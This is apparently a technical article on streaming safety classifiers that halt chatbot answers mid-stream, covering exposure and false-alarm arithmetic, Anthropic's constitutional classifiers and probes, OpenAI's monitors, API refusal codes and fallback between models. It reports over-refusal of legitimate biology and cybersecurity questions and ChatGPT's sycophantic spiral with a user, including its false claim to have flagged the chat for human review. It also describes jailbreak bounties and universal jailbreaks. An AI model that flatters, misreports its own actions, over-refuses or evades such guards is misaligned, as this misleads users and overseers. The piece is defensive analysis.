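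With GPT-4o as the chatbot, the unmodified guard wrongly blocked an average of 28.4% of harmless answers on four benchmarks of sensitive but acceptable requests. FreoStream blocked 7.2%, but removing its reasoning step raised the rate to 28.7%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the chatbot, FreoStream reduced wrongful blocks from 19.4% to 9.4%. As with SentGuard's benchmarks, the rates would probably be lower in everyday use.

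The success rate of deliberate attempts to evade the guard also fell, from 17.2% to 12.5% with GPT-4o. Most of that improvement must come from further training of the streaming guard, because the second verdict can only cancel alarms and can't catch anything the guard has missed. Without the reasoning step, the rate was slightly lower, at 12.0%.

The reasoning runs while the chatbot continues to write, and it can be up to 1,024 tokens long. The time it takes counts toward L, the wait for a verdict in the exposure formula. If the reasoning takes two seconds and the chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, the user sees another 100 tokens before a correct alarm, unless the server holds them back. Wang and colleagues found total running time close to that of the original guard, but total time doesn't measure how much harmful text a user reads before the second verdict.

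Instructions can also become harmful only at the last step. A guide to starting a charity might tell the user to choose a name, build a website, write an appeal, open an account for donations, and then keep the money. The first four steps would suit any honest charity, so a detector should fire at the fifth. Halting there would score very well on the usual measure of exposure, even though the user has already read the first four steps and could guess the last. The halt would be more useful if the last step contained knowledge the user lacked, such as a missing quantity in a dangerous recipe. With enough hold-back, the server could then stop that quantity from being displayed.

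Forecasting doesn't necessarily help in the charity example. After four steps, most continuations describe an honest organisation, so a correct forecast gives a low probability of harm. The guard could fire sooner only if the request or the earlier steps revealed the purpose. If it fired on the first four steps regardless, it would also interrupt people starting real charities.

### Guards that fire before the harm appears

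Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, tested whether guards fire where the harm begins. They took 300 harmful answers in which the harmful words were easy to locate, and people marked the first harmful word in each. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream and the 7-billion-parameter version of SCM both tended to fire well before the marked word, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the guards reacting to single keywords. This finding is compatible with Qwen3Guard-Stream's 86% in the sentence test, because a guard can fire before the harmful words but still within the harmful sentence.

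An early flag like this is an error for a detector, since the text contained no harm when the guard fired. This applies to Qwen3Guard-Stream, whose labels were designed to exclude guesses about later text. For a forecaster, the flag is not an error if most continuations of that prefix would be harmful. StreamGuard's timing test would record it as on time, but all 300 answers turned out harmful, so the test can't distinguish a good forecast from a lucky guess. Doing so would require generating many continuations from each prefix at which the guards fired. If 90% were harmful, the early flags would be good forecasts, but if only 30% were, the guards would mostly be interrupting answers that would have been harmless.

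The relative positions at which NExT-Guard, the team's own guard, fired had an overall distribution that closely matched that of the marked onsets. This doesn't establish that the guard fired at the right place in each answer, because firing too early in some answers could offset firing too late in others.

NExT-Guard doesn't use token labels. It starts from a guard built to judge complete answers, on the theory that such a guard must register signs of harm as it reads. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time, makes these signs easier to pick out. For each feature, Fang and colleagues calculated

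s = (mean on harmful examples − mean on harmless examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

and kept the features with the highest values, typically 32. During generation, the system multiplies the activity of each chosen feature by its s, adds up the results, and halts the answer if the total for a token passes a threshold. The activations are the guard's own, so a developer can use the method with a chatbot whose activations are out of reach.

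NExT-Guard's average F1 on three benchmarks of answers was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best of the other streaming guards. Its whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and no other streaming guard scored above 64. It was level with the best of them on Aegis2.0 and about three points behind on BeaverTails. The whole-answer guard it was built from scored only 63.2 on SafeRLHF, so NExT-Guard's result there may be partly due to the examples used to choose the features, which Fang and colleagues also drew from public safety benchmarks.

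### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A guard that reads an answer once has one chance to be wrong about it. A guard that scores every token has hundreds. If the chance of a false alarm is p at each token, and the n tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a guard wrongly flags one token in 10,000, the chance that it interrupts a harmless 500-token answer is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 4.9%, which is roughly one answer in 20. To interrupt only one harmless answer in 1,000, it could wrongly flag only about one token in 500,000.

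Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard reduce false alarms by waiting for two unsafe tokens in a row before halting. If each token has a 0.0001 chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance of two in a given pair is 0.0001², or one in 100 million. A 500-token answer has 499 such pairs, so about one harmless answer in 200,000 would be interrupted. If the guard flags real harm steadily, the rule delays the halt by only one token.

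But the guard's errors on neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The prefix at token 201 is the prefix at token 200 plus one token, so a guard that was wrong about one will probably be wrong about the other. Suppose the guard still flags 0.01% of harmless tokens overall, but after each false alarm there is a 90% chance that it wrongly flags the next token too. False alarms then come in runs that average ten tokens.

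| Harmless 500-token answers interrupted | One flag is enough | Two flags in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens independent | 4.9% | 0.0005% |
| 90% chance that a false alarm continues at the next token | 0.51% | 0.46% |

When wrong flags are correlated, the same number of them falls in fewer answers, so a single-flag rule wrongly halts fewer answers. Waiting for a second flag then loses nearly all its benefit, because nine in ten runs of wrong flags last long enough to produce one. The two-flag rule filters out isolated errors, but a guard that misclassifies a paragraph about overdoses will stay wrong for many tokens.

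SCM's rule has a different weakness. It counts flags over the whole answer, so it is more likely to halt a long harmless answer than a short one. If the guard had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each token, and ten flags triggered a halt, it would halt about 3% of harmless 500-token answers and 54% of harmless 1,000-token ones. Raising k, the number of flags required, reduces false alarms at any given length but misses more harm. In tests by Li and colleagues, raising k increased the share of flagged answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%.

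Guards built for complete answers were also tested on every prefix of an answer. The table gives the share of harmless answers that each guard wrongly flagged.

| Size of the guard (parameters) | Whole-answer guard, complete text | Whole-answer guard, every prefix | SCM, every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

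The increase has two causes, which the test doesn't separate. The guard has more chances to be wrong, and it has never been trained on unfinished text. SCM makes just as many checks but has low false-alarm rates, which suggests that the main cause is the lack of such training. A developer who runs an ordinary moderation model on a stream should therefore expect many more false alarms than its published accuracy implies.

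### Harm with no single token to stop at

Some harm builds up over many answers and does not begin in any single one. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT persuaded the user Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts, which are more than a million words long. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports that when he ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the conversation, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

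Adler ran classifiers of emotional behaviour on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks after ChatGPT had sent them. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published the classifiers in March 2025, but OpenAI had not committed to using them in its products. According to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, more than 85% of 200 sampled messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

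No token in such a message is the right place to halt. Compliments and phrases like "You're right" are harmless in most conversations. If the guard halted every flagged message, it would cut off almost everything the chatbot wrote to Brooks. Forecasting the rest of the current answer wouldn't help much either, because a complete answer may contain nothing worse than flattery. The harm comes from repetition. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a pattern in which a user presents a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model keeps affirming it, without the pushback a friend or therapist would give.

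A guard for this kind of harm has to score the whole conversation, for instance by counting how many of the last 50 messages showed unwavering agreement. It doesn't need to be fast. The spiral lasted weeks, so a classifier that read only completed messages would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

How often it would raise one in ordinary conversations is unknown. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but its 19 chat logs, like Adler's, came from people who had been through a harmful experience. Chatbots may agree with and praise most of their users, so a provider would need to measure the same signs in conversations that went well before choosing a threshold.

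The chatbot's own account of whether a guard has fired is unreliable. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it said it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start such a review or see whether an automatic flag exists.

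## Halting classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers that can stop their chatbots partway through an answer. These classifiers cover a few dangerous subjects rather than everything the companies' rules forbid. Anthropic's published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and OpenAI's concern biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Both companies now use their models' activations to decide when an answer needs a slower check that takes more compute.

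### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic built its classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer questions it would normally refuse. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and someone without training would need dependable help with most of them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated training data from a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. The permitted list helps keep the classifiers from blocking ordinary chemistry. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the lists and generate new training data.

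A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse writes that data. It writes questions for the items on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards any refusals. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak methods. The researchers also add harmless conversations collected from contractors, which reduces false alarms.

Anthropic trains two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, scores it at every token, and halts generation when a score passes a threshold.

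Each score estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful, so the output classifier is a forecaster. To limit the false alarms that whole-answer labels cause, Sharma and colleagues changed the prediction that training compares with the label:

p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max_{s≤t} σ(z_s)

Here z_t is the raw score at token t, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The setting ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. At first each token's score counts by itself, which keeps training stable. Later the prediction is the highest probability so far. This matches how the guard works in use, because one score above the threshold halts the answer and no later score can undo it. If the guard scores an early word of a harmless answer too high, training then penalises the mistake at every later token too.

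Anthropic tested a first version by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours. None of their methods got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One method seemed to succeed until the researchers found a bug that let the server send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. But the system was far too strict to release, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website.

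A second version, limited to chemical weapons, was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model without guards refused 14%.

### Whether the halt comes early enough

The 95% figure comes from judging complete answers. A guard could score well on that test and still trigger only after the user had read the dangerous part, so Sharma and colleagues ran a further test, which they describe in an appendix.

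The researchers tested the system on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, and it blocked 96.7% of them. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the first token whose score passed the threshold, to simulate what the user would have seen. A language model then compared each fragment with an unguarded model's answer to the same question and judged 117 fragments harmful, which is 1.17% of all attempts.

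The guards in the previous section were mostly measured by how far into the answer they fired. This test grades the text the user is left with, which is closer to what matters. But it omits several things that would make the leak larger.

The 1.17% is a share of all 10,000 attempts, including those the input classifier blocked before there was any answer to leak. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many answers the output classifier halted. If the input classifier had stopped 8,000 attempts, the output classifier would have halted 1,670, and the 117 leaks would be 7% of those halted answers. The input classifier probably did stop a large share. In a separate test on a sample of the outsiders' attacks, adding only the input classifier cut the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

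The count also excludes the 330 attempts that neither classifier blocked. Some of those answers may have been harmless, but if all were harmful, the count would rise from 117 to 447, or about 4.5% of attempts.

The test cuts the text at the exact token, which sets L in the exposure formula to zero, as if the server stopped instantly. A real server would send a few more tokens, and the bug in the first version shows that it might send many more. The test also gives each fragment a single yes-or-no verdict, measured against a full answer, instead of counting harmful tokens, so a short fragment containing one valuable detail might pass as harmless. It treats each attempt separately, although a persistent user could collect fragments from several.

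### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss harmful content that a user had asked the chatbot to disguise. Such an answer looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. It checks the prompt before the answer begins, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the chatbot generates it. They found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training. The input classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, so classification took 50% more compute.

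The next step was to avoid running such a large model on every exchange. In a two-stage cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier can be set to flag exchanges readily, because its false alarms use some extra compute but don't interrupt the user. In Anthropic's version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the large classifier on everything, the first stage therefore used about 33% as much compute and the second about 10%. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's total, so any further saving had to come mainly from there.

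The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Only part of that reduction came from having two stages, because the large classifier was also a newer model with a more efficient set-up, and that change alone cut compute by a factor of three.

### The linear probe

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the chatbot's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a_t is the list of activations from all layers at token t, the probe's raw score is

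z_t = W · a_t + b

where W is the list of weights and b is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a model with 27 billion parameters this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Individual tokens can produce misleading spikes, so training uses the average of the last 16 scores:

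z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

The researchers found that much shorter and much longer windows both let more attacks through. Like the two-flag rule, averaging removes isolated errors but not long runs of them.

The labels still describe the whole exchange, which causes the shared-prefix problem from the previous section. The probe's training deals with it by giving some tokens more influence than others. The loss for an exchange of T tokens is

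loss = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

where both sums run from token 16 to token T. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The weights w_t come from the softmax function, which here gives the most influence to the positions where the probe's score is highest. The temperature τ controls how strongly they dominate, and the researchers set it to 1.

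Suppose an exchange has only two scored positions, an innocent opening with an average score of −4 and a later passage with a score of 2. The softmax gives the opening 0.25% of the weight and the later passage 99.75%. If the label is harmful, the loss is about 0.14. With equal weights it would be about 2.07, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's score up. If the label is harmless, the later passage's high score is a false alarm, and the loss is about 2.12, about twice what equal weights would give. The softmax weighting therefore lets the probe score an innocent opening as harmless with little added loss, while penalizing confident false alarms heavily.

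At run time, the software replaces the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores:

m_t = α z_t + (1 − α) m_{t−1}

The setting α is the weight of the newest score. Take five invented scores, with α at 0.5 and a threshold of 2.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −2 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Moving average | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 2.9 |

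The raw score briefly spikes above the threshold at token 2, but the moving average passes it only at token 5, after two high scores in a row. If the harm began at token 4, smoothing delayed the alarm by one token. A longer memory would increase the delay. With α at about 0.12, which gives a memory similar to a 16-token window, the average takes nine tokens to pass 2 after the score jumps from −2 to 4 and stays there. In the exposure formula, d would then be at least 9, even if the probe's score jumped as soon as the harm began.

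In the production system, passing this threshold doesn't halt the answer. It sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3. If the classifier gives −6, it is −0.5. The classifier can therefore outweigh the probe, but only when its score is strong enough. Combining the two works because they tend to make different mistakes. Two text classifiers agree more often, so adding a second one helps less.

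In a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, only around 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, close to the result for the Haiku classifier. But the probe flagged harmless science questions more often, so it should not halt answers by itself. The test counts an attack as stopped if the guard fires at any point in the answer, even after the harmful part, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. They don't repeat the test of whether the guard fires early enough for any of the new systems, and they don't report how much text the user receives while the second classifier is running.

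### How the four systems compare

Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack each system. It counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack method got the system to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost of the guards | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million queries | Share of production traffic refused |
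|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute figures, which are relative to the guards in the first row and not to the chatbot, are the most convincing part of the comparison. The probe used almost no compute and escalated only about 5.5% of traffic, so the more compute-intensive classifier rarely ran.

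The vulnerability rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were as easy to break as the old pair, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 25% of the time. For the final system, the figure is about 15%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a difference that large from the old pair a little less than 5% of the time. These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since one skilled attacker may find several weaknesses. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through, and the systems protected different Claude models. The newer designs are probably harder to break, but the evidence doesn't support ranking them against each other.

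Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No method got answers to all eight questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. Paid attackers had also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade. According to a footnote, however, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failing to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme therefore doesn't mean that none exists.

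To measure the refusal rate, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, which scores real conversations without acting on them. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the final system refused more than the two designs just before it. The rate doesn't separate false alarms from correct refusals.

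Anthropic ran all these tests itself and chose the questions, and language models graded the answers. The tests cover only CBRN topics, so they don't show how well the same design would work for malware or fraud.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also runs a lightweight check before a more compute-intensive one, but its first check screens for topic, whereas Anthropic's screens for harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier flags conversations about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity and sends them to a safety reasoner. This is a language model trained to sort answers into the categories in OpenAI's list of threats, and it blocks those in the high-risk categories. A student's question about how viruses copy themselves could therefore reach the second check just because it is about biology.

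OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to interrupt the stream, which the company added in July 2026. Activation classifiers, like Anthropic's probe, read the chatbot's activations as it writes. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the server pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. If the check finds harm, the system blocks further generation. Otherwise the stream resumes. OpenAI introduced this for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable of that family's three models, and kept it for GPT-6 Astra. The company uses it only for what it calls higher-risk use cases, and must retrain the classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ.

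The pause limits the damage from a slow second check. In FreoStream, the chatbot keeps writing during the second check, so that check's running time counts toward L. With OpenAI's pause, L covers only the activation classifier's running time, which can be very short. If the first check flags a harmless answer, the answer pauses while the second check runs and then continues, so the user waits but doesn't lose the rest of it. The pause can't protect the user from text they read before it began, and neither system card describes removing that text.

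According to its developer documentation, OpenAI may also delay the stream while it runs further checks on the whole answer, but only for users who may be violating its policies. Streaming begins if the answer passes; otherwise, no tokens appear.

For cybersecurity, the timing also depends on what data OpenAI keeps. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if a business customer has an agreement that OpenAI won't retain its data, a suspicious request may produce an error mid-stream, which halts the answer. For other customers, the documentation describes only a slower response, in which OpenAI temporarily withdraws access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. This can prevent later answers but not the one that triggered it. OpenAI presumably treats the two groups differently because it can't review conversations it hasn't kept.

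GPT-6 Astra has another monitor that checks for the model acting against its user's instructions, for example by deleting files without being asked. It runs asynchronously and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor does so.

Users see a notice during a misuse check. In June 2026, a help page from OpenAI gave the wording as "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." If the answer failed the check, the user saw "This content can't be shown". The page listed two triggers: the content of the request or response, and a run of recent requests that looked risky. In the second case, the checks could apply to everything the account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including questions unrelated to biology or cybersecurity, so a delay doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the current question.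 In June, the checks applied to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and to developers' own apps. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* listed ChatGPT as well.

### How well OpenAI's monitor works

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 monitor on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Checking only the generated text caught 89.7% and 79.8%, so checking the prompts as well added about five points in biology and less than one in cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate or say how far into an answer the monitor fired. It acknowledges that its new cybersecurity safeguards, which block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, can hinder legitimate users. These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which count successful attack methods and refusals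 in real traffic.

There is more outside evidence on OpenAI's guards than on Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The institute had help that real attackers lack, including the text of the policies and the safety reasoner's written reasoning. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private companies later tested GPT-6 Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

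In tests by SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological threats, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the guards, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed.

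A later test did separate the two. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the same model with different safeguards. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests.

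## What follows a halt: refusal signals and handing over to another model

A halt leaves the user with a partial answer. The developer's app has to detect that the answer was cut off, explain why, and keep the next message from triggering the same block. Model providers return a code that identifies the halt, and some can pass the request to a second model.

### What Claude's API returns

Developers' programs send requests to Claude and receive answers through an API. When a classifier halts an answer, the field for the stop reason contains "refusal", and a second field names a policy category and gives a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories. Whether Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any output depends on the category.

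| Category | What it covers | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | No |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other parts of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

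The category can also be empty, so an app should test for the word "refusal" and not for a category. An app can show the explanations to users but shouldn't search them for particular phrases, because Anthropic sometimes changes the wording.

Every HTTP response starts with a status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s a problem with the request, and those in the 500s a server failure. A refusal from Claude comes with code 200. A halt partway through a stream can hardly use another code, because the server sends the code before the first token, when the guard hasn't found anything yet. But Anthropic also uses 200 when it blocks a prompt outright.

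Many companies monitor their software by counting error codes, which misses these refusals. An app could give thousands of users blank or cut-off answers while its error rate stayed at zero. In a batch, where a developer submits many requests to run together, Anthropic lists a refused request as "succeeded". Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately, count the answers that a second model supplied, and raise an alert when the two numbers diverge.

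If the halt comes mid-answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already streamed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens that stops after 300 output tokens costs 2.8 cents. If the classifier blocks the same request before any output, the developer pays 1.6 cents in the biology category and nothing in the cybersecurity category.

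When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it didn't charge for requests blocked before the model produced any output, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, it now charges for these blocks in three categories, which don't include cybersecurity. It chose categories in which it measures few false alarms, so the price list is a rough public guide to which classifiers the company trusts.

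A refused message also causes later prompts to be blocked, even if the user has changed the subject, because each new prompt includes the earlier messages and the classifier checks them again. Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the refused message, or to clear the history. Its sample program clears the whole history, which is simple but discards any harmless earlier work. In Claude's apps, a user who returns to Fable after a block can trigger the classifier again for the same reason, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

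Anthropic advises treating the partial answer as incomplete and discarding it. Half-finished instructions can mislead, and if the model was writing input for an outside tool, the cut usually leaves data that no program can read. If an app has already displayed the partial answer, following this advice means deleting text from the user's screen.

### Codes at Azure and Google

| Service | Prompt blocked | Answer halted |
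|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Status 200, stop reason "refusal" | Status 200, stop reason "refusal" |
| Azure OpenAI | Status 400 | Status 200, finish reason "content_filter" |
| Gemini API | A block reason in the feedback on the prompt | Finish reason "SAFETY" |

On Azure OpenAI, ordinary error monitoring detects blocked prompts but misses halted answers. Microsoft charges the developer for evaluating the prompt in both cases, and for a halted answer it also charges for the tokens generated before the filter acted.

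Google's codes for blocked prompts are less specific than Anthropic's categories. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists one code for prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material, and another, "OTHER", for all remaining reasons. Google directs developers to safety ratings for more detail on a halted answer.

None of these codes specifies what the user should see. In the forum thread *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a developer whose app generated documents with Gemini asked what to do when the stream suddenly stopped. The reply left the choice to the developer, who could end the answer there with an apology, erase it as Google's own Gemini app does, or start again with a different prompt or model.

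### Handing an answer to a second model

Anthropic has automated the last of those options. In the API, unlike in Claude's apps, developers have to request fallback. They can name up to three models, which the server tries in order, or let Anthropic choose one based on the category of the flagged request. In November 2026, Anthropic sent flagged cybersecurity requests from Fable to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, both in the tier below Fable. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback.

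Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch to the second model. If Fable is overloaded, the developer gets the usual error. If the second model is overloaded, the developer gets Fable's refusal with a suggestion of which model to try directly, so a busy app can still show users refusals even with fallback switched on.

Suppose a system administrator asks Fable what to do after a break-in on the company's mail server. Fable writes 200 tokens about disconnecting the server and saving its logs, then starts to explain how the intruder got in. The cybersecurity classifier fires mid-sentence.

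If the app is streaming, the server closes the open block of text and leaves all 200 tokens in place. It then sends an empty block as a marker, which identifies the model that stopped, the model taking over and the category. Opus 4.8 receives the conversation and Fable's 200 tokens, and continues from there on the same stream. The last part of the message lists the tokens each model used, which Anthropic bills separately. The stream's first event had already identified Fable as the model, so an app has to read the marker to label the answer correctly.

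Opus receives only the text of the partial answer, not Fable's private reasoning or any unfinished tool calls. If that reasoning laid out six steps and the partial answer contains two, Opus has to infer the other four from those two.

When the classifier fires before Fable has written anything, the stream begins with Opus. The user waits a little longer for the first text because that wait includes the failed attempt.

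Without streaming, the server drops Fable's 200 tokens, though the developer still pays for them, and Opus answers the question from the beginning without seeing them. So the same request can produce an answer by two models or by one, depending on a setting that most developers choose for speed. Streaming is presumably handled differently because the server can't take back the fragment it has already sent, and a fresh answer below it would repeat or contradict it.

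For about an hour after the switch, the server also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model if they have fallback turned on. This avoids paying for a refusal at every turn, but it means that one false alarm can move a whole conversation to a weaker model. Those later answers carry no marker because no model refused the requests, so a developer has to check the usage record to see which model wrote them. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back.

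Moving a long conversation to another model would also cost more if Anthropic didn't compensate for it. Providers can store a model's calculations for earlier text and charge much less to reuse them than to repeat them. The stored calculations work only for the model that made them, so a second model has to process the earlier text itself. At Fable 5's launch, storing text for a new model cost at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reusing stored text cost a tenth of it. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* says that most refusals with something to refund carry a token that cancels this difference. Developers who write their own retry have five minutes to use the token.

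### What it means to continue from a fragment

If the alarm was false, having the second model continue the answer is convenient because the administrator keeps the advice already on the screen and gets the rest. The main drawback is that the two models may differ in style or in their approach to the problem, which could introduce errors in a long piece of code.

If the alarm was right, continuing the answer with a second model is riskier. The fallback doesn't reduce exposure to the harmful text, and it gives that text to the second model as the start of its own answer. A language model predicts what comes next, so it is more likely to comply with a request when the answer so far already does.

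When Opus takes over from Fable, Anthropic relies on two protections: Opus is less capable in the dangerous fields, and it has its own safety systems, which can also refuse. The first protection is weaker when Opus continues a fragment than when it starts afresh, because Fable might already have written the one idea that Opus couldn't have found, leaving only the easier steps. Withholding Fable's private reasoning reduces this risk, and having Opus start from the beginning, as the server does without streaming, removes it. Anthropic could test how much the risk matters in practice by having Opus answer the same flagged requests with and without the fragment and comparing the results.

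Anthropic normally doesn't let developers supply the opening of an Opus 4.8 answer, according to Bricken and colleagues. After a mid-stream block, developers can do so if the refusal includes a flag that permits it. Otherwise the second model has to start over. Continuing from the fragment also lets the second model use the results of any tools the first model ran on Anthropic's servers, such as a search, without running and paying for them again.

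### Fable 5's first months

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that requests its classifiers flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model) would go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and expected them to flag some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

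That is far more often than the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier probe-based system would have refused on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the higher figure is a share of sessions, not queries. If each session contained 20 requests and 5% of sessions had a single fallback, 0.25% of requests would fall back, which is five times the earlier system's rate. Fable's classifiers also cover whole fields, while the earlier system checked for requests for help with weapons.

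An average over all sessions is a poor guide to what people who work in those fields experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what outside testers found. One of them, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. The article gives both sets of scores that Vals AI published, one with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and one counting every refusal as a failure.

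| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
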